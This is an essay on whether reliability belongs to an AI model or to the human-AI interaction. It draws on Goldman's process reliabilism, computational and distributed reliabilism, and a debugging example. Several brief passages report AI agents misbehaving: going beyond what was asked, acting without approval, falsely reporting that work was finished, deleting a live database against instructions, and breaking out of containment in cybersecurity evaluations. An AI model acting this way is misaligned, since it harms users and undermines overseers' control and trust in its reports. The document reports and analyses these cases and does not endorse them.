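# Whether reliability belongs to the AI model or to the human-AI interaction

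## Reliance, reliability and the question of what to measure

People often accept answers from AI models, such as chatbots and coding assistants, without checking them. Whether they are entitled to do so is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. One influential answer is that a person may accept a result if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning that it usually gets things right. With AI, it is unclear what that process includes. The model produces the answer, but a person writes the question and reads and interprets the reply. Philosophers disagree about how much of this interaction to count as part of the process when measuring its reliability.

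*Reliabilism Applied*, a blog post by sotto voce, describes a programmer who asks a model to find a bug in some code. The model answers that the loop on line 47 contains an off-by-one error, and that changing < to <= will fix it. (An off-by-one error is a miscount by a single step. For example, a loop meant to handle items 1 to 10 will stop after item 9 if it runs only while the counter is less than 10. Adding the equals sign lets it reach item 10.) The programmer finds this plausible, accepts the fix and moves on.

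The programmer's reliance is warranted if she has adequate epistemic standing to believe the output or to act on it. Finding the bug on line 47 isn't enough, since a program that named lines at random would sometimes be right too. The way she got the answer has to make it a good basis for belief or action. The model's record with similar bugs is an obvious thing to check. But a vague request to "fix my code" gets different results from a detailed one that includes error messages, as sotto voce points out. The programmer could also have read line 47 herself before agreeing.

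### Process reliabilism

The theory behind the appeal to reliability is process reliabilism, whose standard source is the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Goldman observed that wishful thinking, confused reasoning, hunches and hasty generalisation produce error much of the time, whereas perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection mostly produce truths. He proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that caused it, meaning the tendency of that process to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.

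Justification then comes in degrees. Someone who believes they have just seen a mountain goat is better justified after a good look from thirty yards than after a glimpse from far away, because hasty looks at distant things go wrong more often. Goldman set no exact threshold for reliability. The threshold is below perfect reliability, so a justified belief can be false, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts it well above one half.

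The word "true" fits the diagnosis of a bug better than the fix, which either works or doesn't. So reliability is better understood as the tendency of a process to yield true or otherwise correct results in the conditions where people use it. Those conditions matter because a model may be excellent at handling common mistakes in a popular programming language and poor at handling subtle ones in an obscure language.

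The believer need not know the success rate. Many philosophers had assumed that a person with a justified belief can say what justifies it, and Goldman rejected this with the example of forgotten evidence. Someone learns a fact from a good source, keeps the belief for years and forgets the source. The belief is still justified, even though the person can no longer say what supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry, *Reliabilism*, explains more generally that a person can be justified in believing something without being justified in thinking that they are. On this view, the programmer could be justified in accepting the diagnosis with no idea how often such diagnoses are right.

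Some philosophers think reliabilism counts too many beliefs as justified. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against having it. One day the power leads him to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour judges that this belief is unjustified, however reliable the power is. A first-time user of an unfamiliar model is a bit like Norman, though most users have some track record to go on.

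Goldman did allow for evidence that counts against a process. In Goldman's example, Jones has genuine memories of being seven years old, but Jones's parents, whom Jones has every reason to trust, falsely say that the memories aren't real. If Jones goes on believing the memories anyway, the beliefs are unjustified, even though real memory produced them. Goldman's explanation is that Jones could have used another reliable process, taking the parents' evidence into account, but didn't. By the same reasoning, a programmer whose trustworthy colleague has just warned her that the model is hopeless with this codebase can't just ignore the warning, even if the colleague is mistaken.

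### Process types and single episodes

A success rate belongs to a type of process. The programmer's acceptance of one fix is only right or wrong. Goldman therefore defined a process as a type, meaning a general procedure that turns inputs into outputs. Only types have statistical properties, such as producing truth 80% of the time. Calling a single episode reliable is shorthand for saying that it belongs to a type with a good success rate.

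"Tendency" can mean how often the process actually succeeds over the long run, or how often it would succeed across realistic situations, including ones that never occur. Goldman left the choice open because people ordinarily expect the two rates to be about the same. With AI they may differ, because a developer can replace a model after a few months, and there may then be only a handful of actual cases of a rare kind of bug.

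Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, draw the same distinction for people who make predictions with AI, such as a doctor classifying skin lesions. They hold fixed the task, the AI system and the protocol by which the human consults it. The cases can vary, and so can the person, as long as each person has the right qualifications. Their claims about reliability apply to this repeatable process rather than to any single consultation.

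Two people can also reach the same belief by different types of process. In Richard Feldman's example, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an expert and a novice bird-watcher see a bird land on a branch, and both correctly believe it is a pink-spotted flycatcher. The expert matches the bird against stored knowledge of the species, while the novice jumps to the conclusion out of excitement, so only the expert's belief is justified. Similarly, two programmers might accept the same fix to line 47, one after tracing the loop on paper and the other because the reply looked tidy.

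Every episode also falls under many types at once, from "asking a language model" to "asking this model about this sort of loop". Philosophers call the difficulty of saying which type determines the reliability the generality problem. In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman raises a closely related problem for users of AI.

### Conditional reliability

Goldman soon had to revise the first definition, which counted a process as reliable if it mostly produced true beliefs. By that definition, even a perfect memory is unreliable when the original beliefs were false. If someone learned the wrong year for Lincoln's birth and remembers it faithfully, the mistake was in the learning. Inference raises the same problem, because flawless reasoning from false premises will often lead to a false conclusion.

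So Goldman separated processes that take beliefs as inputs, such as memory and inference, from those that don't, such as (on most accounts) perception. A process that takes beliefs as inputs needs only conditional reliability, which means that enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. The resulting belief is justified if the process is conditionally reliable and the input beliefs were themselves justified. Those input beliefs may have come from other beliefs, which must also be justified, and so on back to processes that took no beliefs as inputs.

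Errors accumulate over a long chain of steps. Suppose that the model's diagnosis is right nine times in ten, that the recommended fix is right nine times in ten when the diagnosis is, and that the edit to the file is right nine times in ten when the recommendation is. The whole sequence then succeeds about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Goldman conceded in a note that a series of reliable steps can add up to a very unreliable whole, but replied that his theory was meant to capture the ordinary notion of justification, which people had formed without noticing the problem.

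This idea carries over quite well to models, although strictly it concerns a person's beliefs, and a prompt is not a belief of the model's. If the programmer reports that the program crashes when saving a file, but it actually crashes when loading one, we can learn little about the model's quality from a wrong diagnosis. The model may be very good at finding bugs that users have described correctly.

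Her own step, from the output to a belief, is also conditional, and its reliability depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the claim itself, "the bug is on line 47", then a habit of believing everything on the screen has perfect conditional reliability, because whenever the claim is true, so is the resulting belief. If the input is instead her belief that the model gave this answer, it will nearly always be true, whether or not the answer is correct, because she can read the screen. The step from "the model's answer is line 47" to "the bug is on line 47" then leads to the truth only as often as the answers she accepts are correct. On this second description, the success rate depends on the model even though the process runs wholly inside her head.

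### Believing, relying and delegating

"Accepting the fix" can mean several things. *Trusting Machines*, an earlier post by sotto voce, separates belief, reliance and delegation, and treats whether each is warranted as a separate question. The programmer believes the output if she takes it as a reason to think that the bug is on line 47. She relies on it if she lets it guide what she does while remaining the one who acts. She delegates if she gives the system authority to act or decide within limits, such as by letting it edit her files.

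A person can reasonably rely on an answer without believing it, because practical considerations bear differently on reliance and belief. Alonso (2014), in *What is reliance?*, describes reliance as an attitude meant to guide thought and action sensibly, given one's ends, and which people therefore adopt and revise for practical reasons in a way they don't adopt beliefs. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* treats reliance as a matter of action rather than attitude, but also as answerable to practical reasons. If the programmer has a backup and a good set of tests, trying the fix takes her a minute. She might sensibly try it even if the model is right only 40% of the time, but it would be silly to believe the diagnosis on that basis before the tests had run.

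Ferrario and colleagues use "reliance" in a narrower technical sense, only for arrangements in which the final answer is always either the human's own prediction or the AI's, unaltered. "Warranted reliance" requires the broad sense, which includes both believing an output and acting on it.

Delegation also makes it less obvious what a correct result would be, whichever of two definitions is used. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) define delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task, and note that an instruction like "fix a piece of code" also hands over most of the decisions about how to do it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) has a more demanding definition, which also requires the transfer of responsibility and accountability, and clear roles and boundaries. sotto voce imagines an agent that makes exactly the change its user intended and thereby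 opens a security hole the user had not foreseen. The agent was reliable at carrying out the user's intention but not at bringing about a good outcome.

User complaints support the same conclusion. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent had departed from its user's expectations about how to do the job, excluding plain inability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. They found 4,367 posts that described at least one such failure. Some agents went beyond the request, took consequential steps without approval or falsely reported that they had finished. An agent could find every off-by-one error in a codebase and still do all of these things, so a success rate for delegated work means little until someone has specified the goal.

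### Calibration

Reliability is easy to confuse with calibration, the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Bas van Fraassen's example of a weather forecaster who announces a probability of rain each morning. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated over a year if it rained on 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and so on.

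Goldman later pointed out that perfect calibration is easy to achieve. Someone who is right 70% of the time and holds every opinion with 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but may have no good reason for that figure in any particular case. Goldman denied that such a state of mind is automatically a perfectly reliable one. Jeffrey Dunn has defended calibration as a measure, arguing that we should look at the process behind the opinions and how it would do in similar circumstances, where a lucky 70% would not hold up. A model can also be reliable but badly calibrated, for example if it is right 95% of the time but presents every answer as certain.

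The difference matters in practice for the programmer. Two models might each be right about 70% of the time and well calibrated, but one attaches 70% confidence to every answer, while the other attaches 99% to half its answers and 41% to the rest. Only the second helps her decide which answers to check. A model may also offer no usable signal; sotto voce criticizes the tone for being equally confident for a familiar pattern and for a guess. Calibration also applies to the programmer, because her confidence in the diagnosis can be too high or too low for how often such diagnoses are right.

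### Three candidates

The process that must be reliable could be the model, the user's own thinking, or the joint process that includes both. If it is the model, the relevant measure is model reliability, which is how often the model's outputs are correct, whatever users make of them. If it is the user's thinking, the relevant measure is how well the programmer handles the words on her screen, and the model is part of her surroundings. The joint process runs from her question through the model's output to what she ends up believing or doing. Its measure is joint reliability, which is how often that process ends in a correct belief or decision.

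In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) call the model's reliability "computer reliability" and that of the joint process "human-computer reliability". Goldman, writing long before people could consult language models, limited the belief-forming process to events inside the believer's nervous system, "though with some hesitation".

Model reliability and joint reliability can differ a good deal. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 90 of 100 bugs like the one on line 47. A programmer who accepts every diagnosis is right 90 times. Another tests each diagnosis, catches six of the ten errors, finds those bugs without help, and is right 96 times. A third distrusts machines, replaces 20 correct diagnoses with wrong guesses, and is right 70 times. Model reliability is 90% in all three cases, while joint reliability ranges from 70% to 96%. Over-trust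 is relying on a model more than its reliability on the task supports. If joint reliability is what matters, a user's over-trust seems to become part of the reliability that was supposed to justify the trust. sotto voce raises the question of whether the user is part of the process, expresses uncertainty, and then treats the AI system as the whole process, calling this "a simplifying assumption, not a resolution".

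## The view that the model is the unit

sotto voce's assumption has more going for it than convenience. Scientists relied on computers whose workings nobody could follow long before language models existed, and philosophers of science had to explain why that was reasonable. One explanation, computational reliabilism, puts the reliability in the machine. The user then belongs to the circumstances in which the machine works, much as the weather belongs to the circumstances in which people see.

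### Computational reliabilism

The problem arose with computer simulations, such as those of epidemics or the climate. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person if the person doesn't know every part of it that bears on whether to believe the result. A simulation runs through too many steps for anyone to check, so if scientists had to check them all, as a mathematician checks a proof, nobody would be entitled to believe a simulation's results.

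Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, reject that requirement and adapt Goldman's theory with very few changes. Let S be a person, p a statement about the results of a simulation, and t a time. If S believes p at t as a result of m, and m is a reliable computer simulation, then S's belief is justified. They replace Goldman's m, a process in the believer's head, with the simulation, so the only success rate in the formula is the simulation's. Schmidt and Blatt object to this because a person still has to read the result and form a belief.

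In another respect, Durán and Formanek ask more of people than Goldman did. Someone can be justified in believing a result without first showing that the simulation is reliable. But a researcher who claims that a method of checking simulations is reliable must give reasons, because the method may be faulty too. For instance, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start from a random arrangement of residents, and nobody should trust its results if the random-number generator isn't random. Each check depends on further checks, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where these end.

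They list four sources of reasons for thinking a simulation reliable:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis, which looks for results on which several differently built models agree.
- The history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, which shows which techniques have worked before.
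- Expert knowledge, which guides the choice of assumptions and the judgement of whether a result is plausible.

Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger than expert knowledge, which is weak by itself. Climate scientists have to rely on expertise more than most scientists do, because they have little data for validation.

Their example of robustness analysis is a pair of flu simulations by Marco Ajelli and colleagues. One represented individual Italians and their contacts, while the other divided the population into cells linked by travel. The epidemic peaked at nearly the same time in both, but a larger share of the population was infected in the second, by 5–10%. So researchers have good reason to believe the predicted timing of the epidemic, but less reason to believe its exact predicted size.

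Not all of this carries over to language models. According to sotto voce's *Learning from Models*, verification in the traditional sense is impossible for them, because developers don't write down equations for the program to solve. The model learns its weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) from data. Validation is still possible, but the test data often come from the same distribution as the training data. Robustness analysis calls for models with different structures, so agreement among ten copies of one model would be weak evidence. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

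### Three families of indicators

Durán later extended the theory to algorithms in general, including machine learning, and sorted the reasons into three families of "reliability indicators". The first, technical performance, includes error rates, data handling and tolerance of new domains. The second, computer-based scientific practice, concerns whether the developers have built sound concepts and theories into the system. The third, the social construction of reliability, covers the debate, testing and replication through which communities accept or reject the system's outputs. The latest statement of the theory is Durán's *Beyond Transparency* (2026).

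Durán's main example of why reliability takes more than technical performance is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang developed in 2016. They used about 1,850 ID photos to build it, and it classifies faces as criminal or non-criminal. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result didn't come from fitting quirks of the training photos. Durán still judges the network unreliable because it has no connection to any accepted theory of crime.

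This verdict is awkward for a reliabilist. If the classifier were right about new faces nearly all the time, that should count in its favour whatever theory lay behind it. The verdict is easier to defend as a prediction, since a system with no sound theory behind it may well fail on photos from elsewhere. Durán also doubts that the accuracy would hold up on a larger and more varied set. On that reading, the indicators are evidence of reliability rather than a further requirement for justified belief.

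The third family can limit a claim of reliability without overturning it. Researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists then warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, and the team's leader largely agreed that this was a danger for people with weak immune systems. The debate helped settle which patients the recommendation was good for.

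In an earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán understood reliability as the frequency of good outputs. In the 2026 chapter, Durán prefers to understand it as a propensity, meaning how well the system would do over an appropriate range of cases. This suits AI models better because their track records are short.

### How much the process includes

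In a footnote to *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, Durán (2025) adds that the process includes both the algorithm, understood as a piece of logic and mathematics, and the social, technical and scientific context in which people design, use and maintain it. The 2026 chapter accordingly uses the term reliable "algorithmic system" and compares such a system to a microscope, whose reliability depends on the optics, on what the observer already knows, and on a scientific community that can judge what observers report.

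Even if the process includes how people use the algorithm, and therefore includes the user, Durán's definition still bases reliability on outputs. A system is reliable if most of what it produces is true or scientifically valid. Similarly, training a microscope's operators may give them clearer images, but we can still count clear images rather than biologists' correct conclusions. Including use in the process takes in more of the causes of good outputs, but not the conclusions users draw from them.

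One of Durán's own cases is hard to fit with this reading. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a patient because prescriptions for the patient's pets were under the patient's name. Durán suggests that doctors should check such a flag against the patient's medical history, and that the relevant community may then confirm that the system is reliable overall. The check may well prevent harm by correcting the doctor's conclusion, but the system's output is still wrong. Anyone who calls NarxCare reliable because doctors catch its mistakes is measuring the reliability of the doctor and the system together.

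### Eyesight in fog

The case for treating the user as a condition rests on the fact that the success rate of a single perceptual process varies with the conditions. A person who can recognise a barn on a clear day may fail to do so in fog, but we don't conclude that they have a different kind of eyesight on foggy days or that their eyesight is unreliable in general.

Reliabilists have to specify a range of situations anyway, because every success rate depends on one. Beddor's *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (2026) describes two ways to set the range, using either situations close to the believer's actual one or conditions that are normal for the process. Engineers state the range explicitly. Pan and colleagues hold that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a stated "operational envelope", a set of conditions that includes the intended users and the kinds of input the system will receive.

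Durán applies the idea to a face-recognition system that works well until people start wearing surgical masks. Its operators should then suspend, rather than revoke, their judgement that it is reliable until people stop wearing masks or a developer adapts the method to covered faces. Durán calls this conditional reliability. Goldman uses the same term for a notion that concerns whether the inputs are true, while Durán's concerns whether the circumstances still suit the method. Those circumstances can include a country's medical practice. IBM's Watson for Oncology had some success in the United States, which IBM reportedly exaggerated, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' best judgements.

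The conditions that affect a model's accuracy include how the programmer describes the bug. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 95% of bugs from detailed descriptions and 60% from vague ones. A team that writes detailed descriptions 90% of the time will get correct diagnoses 91.5% of the time, while a team that writes them 20% of the time will get correct diagnoses 67% of the time. On the view that the model is the unit, both teams use the same process under different conditions. The model's reliability is the pair of rates, from which each team can work out its own average.

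Unlike fog, a vague prompt is made by the person who has to deal with it. But drivers can also create their own poor conditions, by driving at night with the headlights off, and their eyesight stays the same. A more important difference is that drivers can usually see that it is foggy, while a user may not notice that a prompt is vague. That gives the user a reason to be cautious about relying on the answer, but it doesn't change how often the model is right when prompts are vague.

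### A badly worded prompt

Even so, *Sotto Voce* suggests that calling the user's contribution a condition may avoid the question. Suppose someone pastes in forty lines, types "fix my code" and gets a wrong diagnosis. The wording could be an external condition under which the model does worse, or an input that the model works on. Writing the prompt could also be part of the process, in which case a careless programmer and a careful one use different processes even with the same model.

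Someone who wants to assess the model alone does best to treat the user's prompt as an input to the process being assessed. Beddor illustrates reliability with a vending machine that tends to deliver whatever item the customer has selected. If a customer who wants chocolate presses the button for crisps, the machine should deliver crisps. Goldman's conditional reliability, which requires a process to do well only when its inputs are true, also supports treating prompts as inputs. A defender of this view can therefore measure how often the model is right when its prompts are good, without counting the writing of prompts as part of the process.

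But "fix my code" isn't false, so requiring true inputs doesn't exclude it. The defender has to replace truth with something like adequacy, meaning that the prompt makes the task clear and contains the information needed to do it. We can test adequacy by asking whether a competent programmer could find the bug from the same prompt. This is fairer than defining an adequate prompt as one that gets a correct answer, which would make every model perfectly reliable because we could blame each failure on the prompt.

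On this view, some failures that look like the user's are the model's, such as when an agent can handle "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this weakness by rewording instructions without changing their meaning. It divides an agent's accuracy on the new versions by its original accuracy and caps the result at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.

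Even a hopeless prompt can belong in a test of the model, because some responses to it are better than others. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and abstains or refers the matter to a person. By the same standard, a model succeeds if it responds to "fix my code" by asking for the error message and fails if it makes up a bug. Testers can score both responses without knowing who wrote the prompt.

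Long conversations are harder to treat this way. The programmer's fourth message depends on the model's first three replies, and if that message is confused, a misleading reply may be the reason. Testers can treat everything up to that point as fixed input, but then they can't measure how much the model contributed to the confusion.

### Comparing models and tracing faults

Leaving the user out also makes models easier to compare in practice. As sotto voce notes, researchers could measure a model's accuracy on a thousand debugging tasks, then give the same prompts to a second model. Any difference in the results would come from the models. If they gave each model to a different group of programmers, the difference might come from the programmers.

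When reliability is measured for the model alone, other people can reuse the results. A company choosing among five models for 1,000 programmers needs five tests if it measures models, and 5,000 if it measures every pairing of model and programmer. In practice it would test a sample of programmers, but it would still have to recruit them and watch them work. However, Pan and colleagues insist that evidence of reliability covers only the exact configuration tested, so a developer who changes the model, a prompt or a tool has to test the affected parts again.

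Faults are also easier to trace. Durán sorts serious errors by what was wrong with the indicators that gave people confidence. In the mask case, the indicator was sound only for uncovered faces. Wu and Zhang relied on the wrong indicator, high accuracy, when they needed a theory of crime. In the NarxCare case, an indicator was missing because nobody had considered whether the system could tell an owner's prescriptions from a pet's.

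Sometimes a failure can be traced to an exact fault. About 37 seconds after launch, an Ariane 5 rocket went off course and destroyed itself. Investigators found that its guidance software had tried to convert a 64-bit number, representing horizontal velocity, into a 16-bit format that was too small for it. The module had worked on Ariane 4, and engineers reused it without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket's flight, so they also failed to notice that the conditions had changed.

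### When no human forms a belief

In fully automated use, no user reviews the output before it takes effect. Schmidt and Blatt grant that assessing a system alone might make sense when it makes decisions without human involvement. For example, a coding agent may edit files, run the tests and deploy the result with nobody approving each step. Goldman's theory of justified belief doesn't apply to such a run if nobody forms a belief, but the result can still be correct or incorrect.

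Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability as a property of the agent. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks, using twelve metrics for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. To measure the consistency of outcomes, for example, they ran each task several times, took the share of successes *p*, and scored the task (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They found that overall reliability improved much less than accuracy across 24 months of model releases.

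Rabanser and colleagues distinguish an agent's reliability from its accuracy, since an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. Someone who delegates a task needs to know both. Accuracy indicates whether the agent will probably do the job, while the reliability metrics help to show whether past success predicts future success and how bad a failure could be. They mention Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it.

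Pan and colleagues report that in recent cybersecurity evaluations, agents got past the barriers meant to contain them, or used connections left open to them, and affected real systems while the usual safeguards were reduced or switched off. No user was accepting or rejecting the agents' outputs one by one, so a user's acceptance policy (habits of accepting, checking or rejecting outputs) can't explain what happened. People were still involved, since they had set up the tests, and Pan and colleagues count weak oversight of the test environment among the failures. The natural unit here is the agent, which includes tools, memory and permissions as well as the language model, because the same model without a network connection could not have reached those systems.

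### From model reliability to users' results

Most people who ask a chatbot a question do form a belief, and a benchmark score leaves out a lot that matters to them. sotto voce points out that benchmarks don't capture a particular user's codebase, type of bug or way of prompting, which better benchmarks could partly fix. But testing the model alone can't show how often users end up right, because they may reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and takes the wrong action, even though no single component appears to have failed.

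A defender can reply that we need model reliability to predict users' results. Let *m* be model reliability, *a* the chance that the user ends up right when the model is right, and *c* the chance that the user ends up right when the model is wrong. Then:

joint reliability = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *c*

For the programmer who tested every diagnosis, *m* was 0.9, *a* was 1 and *c* was 0.6, which gives a joint reliability of 96%. For the programmer who distrusted machines, *a* was 70/90 and *c* was 0, which gives 70%. Studies of users can estimate *a* and *c*, but someone has to test the model to find *m*. Schmidt and Blatt accept this, and say that joint reliability depends largely on the computer's reliability. As long as *a* is greater than *c* and neither changes, a more reliable model will give the user better results.

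They may well change, however. Suppose developers raise *m* from 0.9 to 0.95. If the careful programmer keeps testing every diagnosis, her joint reliability rises from 96% to 98%. If the better answers lead her to stop testing and accept everything, *c* falls to 0 and her joint reliability is 95%, slightly lower than the 96% she had with the worse model.

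## The view that the interaction is the unit

Tests of the model alone would not have predicted that a better model could leave the programmer slightly worse off. If the interaction is the unit, it is the joint process that has to be reliable. Philosophers have reached this view from opposite directions. Sanford Goldberg and Kourken Michaelian start with the person who forms the belief and extend the process to other people and then to machines. Schmidt and Blatt start with the computer and add the person who reads its results.

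### Learning from a speaker

Goldberg's *Relying on Others* (2010) is about testimony, which in philosophy means telling people things. Gerken's *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others* (2012) illustrates the book's central dispute with two hearers. One believes something true that a competent and sincere speaker says. The other believes the same thing from a speaker who is trying to mislead but has the facts wrong and accidentally tells the truth. Goldberg and the critics agree that only the first hearer gains knowledge.

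Goldberg also thinks the second hearer's belief is unjustified, even if nothing went wrong in that hearer's own mind. On Goldberg's account, the process that produced the belief includes the speaker's testimony and the thinking behind it, including the attempt to deceive. This contradicts process individualism, the view that every process relevant to justifying a person's belief lies in that person's own mind.

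The argument relies on a comparison with memory. Someone who formed a belief badly and remembers it perfectly still has an unjustified belief, so an assessment of the memory has to include how the person first formed the belief. Goldberg holds that a hearer depends on a speaker in much the same way as a person who remembers depends on their earlier self, so a belief the speaker formed badly is still unjustified when the hearer accepts it.

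Goldman's category of conditionally reliable processes covered only those that take beliefs as inputs, whereas a hearer's input is what somebody says. Goldberg therefore defined a wider category, with three conditions:

- The process is a cognitive one, and the reliability of its outputs depends on the reliability of its inputs.
- It has inputs whose reliability we can assess.
- Those inputs are themselves outputs of a cognitive process, of a type whose reliability we can assess.

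Testimony meets all three, though Gerken worries that some perception does too.

Goldberg's best example is less extreme than a lie. An honest and usually reliable speaker glances at an object in poor light, from some distance, and correctly says what it is, but the glance was not quite good enough for knowledge. Goldberg thinks that the hearer doesn't know either, and that bad luck can't explain this, because neither the speaker nor the surroundings are generally unreliable. The simplest explanation is that the glance is part of the process that produces the hearer's belief. Gerken replies that the hearer may lack knowledge and still be justified. Goldberg has continued to criticise individualism, and argues in *Testimonial reliance* (2024) that individualist theories can't represent some important features of relying on another person's word.

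An AI model is more like an honest speaker than a liar. It may be a little less reliable with an obscure programming language, and its answers about that language will look just like its others.

### Clocks, thermometers and chatbots

Goldberg's conditions fit the programmer's case quite well. How often she ends up right depends on how often the model's answers are right, which testers can measure. But Goldberg also requires the answers to come from a cognitive process, and it is doubtful whether a language model's computation counts as one.

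In *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief*, Goldberg refuses to extend the belief-forming process to a mere mechanism, such as a clock. A clock can be accurate or inaccurate, but it can't be rational or irresponsible the way a speaker can. Goldberg also needs to limit what the process includes, because countless things in the world carry information and nobody could assess a process that included them all.

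Freiman (2023) argues that the beliefs people get from conversational AI are based on neither testimony nor instruments. Theories of instrument-based belief deal with reading signs, such as the position of a needle, rather than content in ordinary language. Theories of testimony usually assume that the speaker is a person.

Michaelian (2014), in *JFGI*, argues that Goldberg should have included instruments as well as speakers in the process that forms a belief. Suppose someone who has been indoors all day wants to know how warm it is outside. In one case, a person who has just come in says that it is about 35°C. In another, a thermometer outside the window shows about 35°C. The resulting belief seems to depend on the reliability of the source in the same way in both cases. Michaelian concludes that if the speaker's thinking is part of the process, so is the working of the thermometer. Michaelian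 calls this view distributed reliabilism, and defends it only on the condition that Goldberg was right to include speakers.

Michaelian has two replies to Goldberg's reason for excluding instruments. The first is that people do assess instruments, although by fewer standards, mainly reliability. The second is that how far a process extends should depend on what the process is like, not on whether we are prepared to hold its parts responsible.

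Michaelian still needs a limit on what counts as part of the process, and mentions several without choosing between them. One includes things that process information and excludes things that merely carry it, so an instrument that calculates a tree's age would be part of the process but the tree's rings would not. Another, from the philosopher Orestis Palermos, requires continuous mutual interaction between the person and the resource. A language model always passes the first test, because it processes information even when it answers a single question. A long debugging session might pass Palermos's test, but a single question and answer probably would not.

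One of Michaelian's examples shows that deciding what belongs to a process isn't enough to determine whether it is reliable. A man called Temp reads the room temperature from a thermometer that looks normal but gives random readings. A hidden helper keeps adjusting the room to match them, so Temp is always right, yet he doesn't seem to know the temperature. Michaelian suggests that distributed reliabilism can explain this because it counts the broken thermometer as part of the process. But including the thermometer doesn't change the success rate, which stays at 100% as long as the helper keeps adjusting the room. The process counts as unreliable only if we also consider rooms without a helper. Assessing a joint process therefore requires choosing a range of conditions, just as assessing a model does.

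### What the user contributes

Michaelian divides the user's contribution into selection, assembly and endorsement.

Selection means choosing a resource. The programmer can ask a model, search the web, ask a colleague or rely on her own memory. People can be good at choosing. In studies that Michaelian cites, people had to choose between recalling the answer to an arithmetic problem and working it out on paper. They seemed to decide by a feeling of knowing, which reliably predicted whether they could recall the answer.

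Assembly means putting the resources together and keeping them working. The programmer pastes in the code and the error message, gives the model access to the right files, and notices if its answers no longer address the problem. Endorsement is the decision to accept or reject an answer. Michaelian stresses that people usually make such decisions automatically and unconsciously, so someone can endorse an answer without considering it.

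These contributions affect different parts of the formula for joint reliability, *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *c*. The programmer raises *m*, the chance that the answer is right, by choosing a suitable model and giving it a detailed prompt. Her endorsement affects *a* and *c*, the chances that she ends up right when the model is right and when it is wrong. On the joint view, selection and assembly are part of what we assess rather than conditions under which the model works, so a person who writes bad prompts takes part in a less reliable process.

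But some users contribute very little. Michaelian notes that people are barely better than chance at detecting lies, and Michaelian and Arango-Muñoz, in *Collaborative Memory Knowledge*, add that people who know little about a subject can't meaningfully evaluate what they retrieve about it. People may also accept a claim because it is easy to process and so feels true. That feeling is a poor guide to a language model's output, which can be just as fluent when it is wrong.

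This is a problem for virtue reliabilism, a rival theory on which knowledge requires both a reliable process and success that is due, to a significant degree, to the person's own abilities. Its defenders often discuss Otto, a character the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers invented. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down in a notebook whatever he expects to need. He chose the notebook, keeps it up to date and always has it with him, so he deserves a lot of credit when it gives him a true belief. A tourist who asks the first passer-by for directions deserves much less, but still seems to learn the way. Michaelian doubts that anyone can say how much credit is enough, and prefers a theory that doesn't require any.

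Distributed reliabilism therefore applies even to the programmer who accepts every diagnosis. She takes part in a joint process that is right 90% of the time, and nearly all the credit belongs to the model. Some philosophers will find this too generous to her. Michaelian admits that the theory gives up the intuition that knowledge must be an achievement of the knower.

Evaluators can assess the whole process and still examine its parts. Michaelian points out that epistemologists can treat remembering as a single process without ignoring that it is very complex. Similarly, a company that measures joint reliability can still investigate whether failures come from bad prompts, bad answers or careless acceptance. This takes more records than testing the model does, but it can uncover faults that no test of the model would find.

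### From the computer to the belief

Schmidt and Blatt reach a similar conclusion by asking what computational reliabilism is a theory of. We can set out their argument in four steps:

1. Computational reliabilism concerns the justification of a person's belief in a computer's results.
2. Such a belief is justified if the process that leads to it is reliable.
3. That process consists of the computation and the person's interpretation of the result.
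4. So the process that has to be reliable includes both.

Some proponents of this view object that Durán and Formanek's definition starts with a person's belief but assigns reliability to something that stops before the person has formed that belief.

Schmidt and Blatt give the example of an object-recognition system that labels something on a robot's screen "door, 100%", where the percentage is the system's confidence score. An inexperienced user might conclude that the object is beyond reasonable doubt a door, while someone who knows the system's limitations, such as one of its developers, will probably be more cautious. They conclude that the same result can be part of a reliable process for the expert and an unreliable one for the novice.

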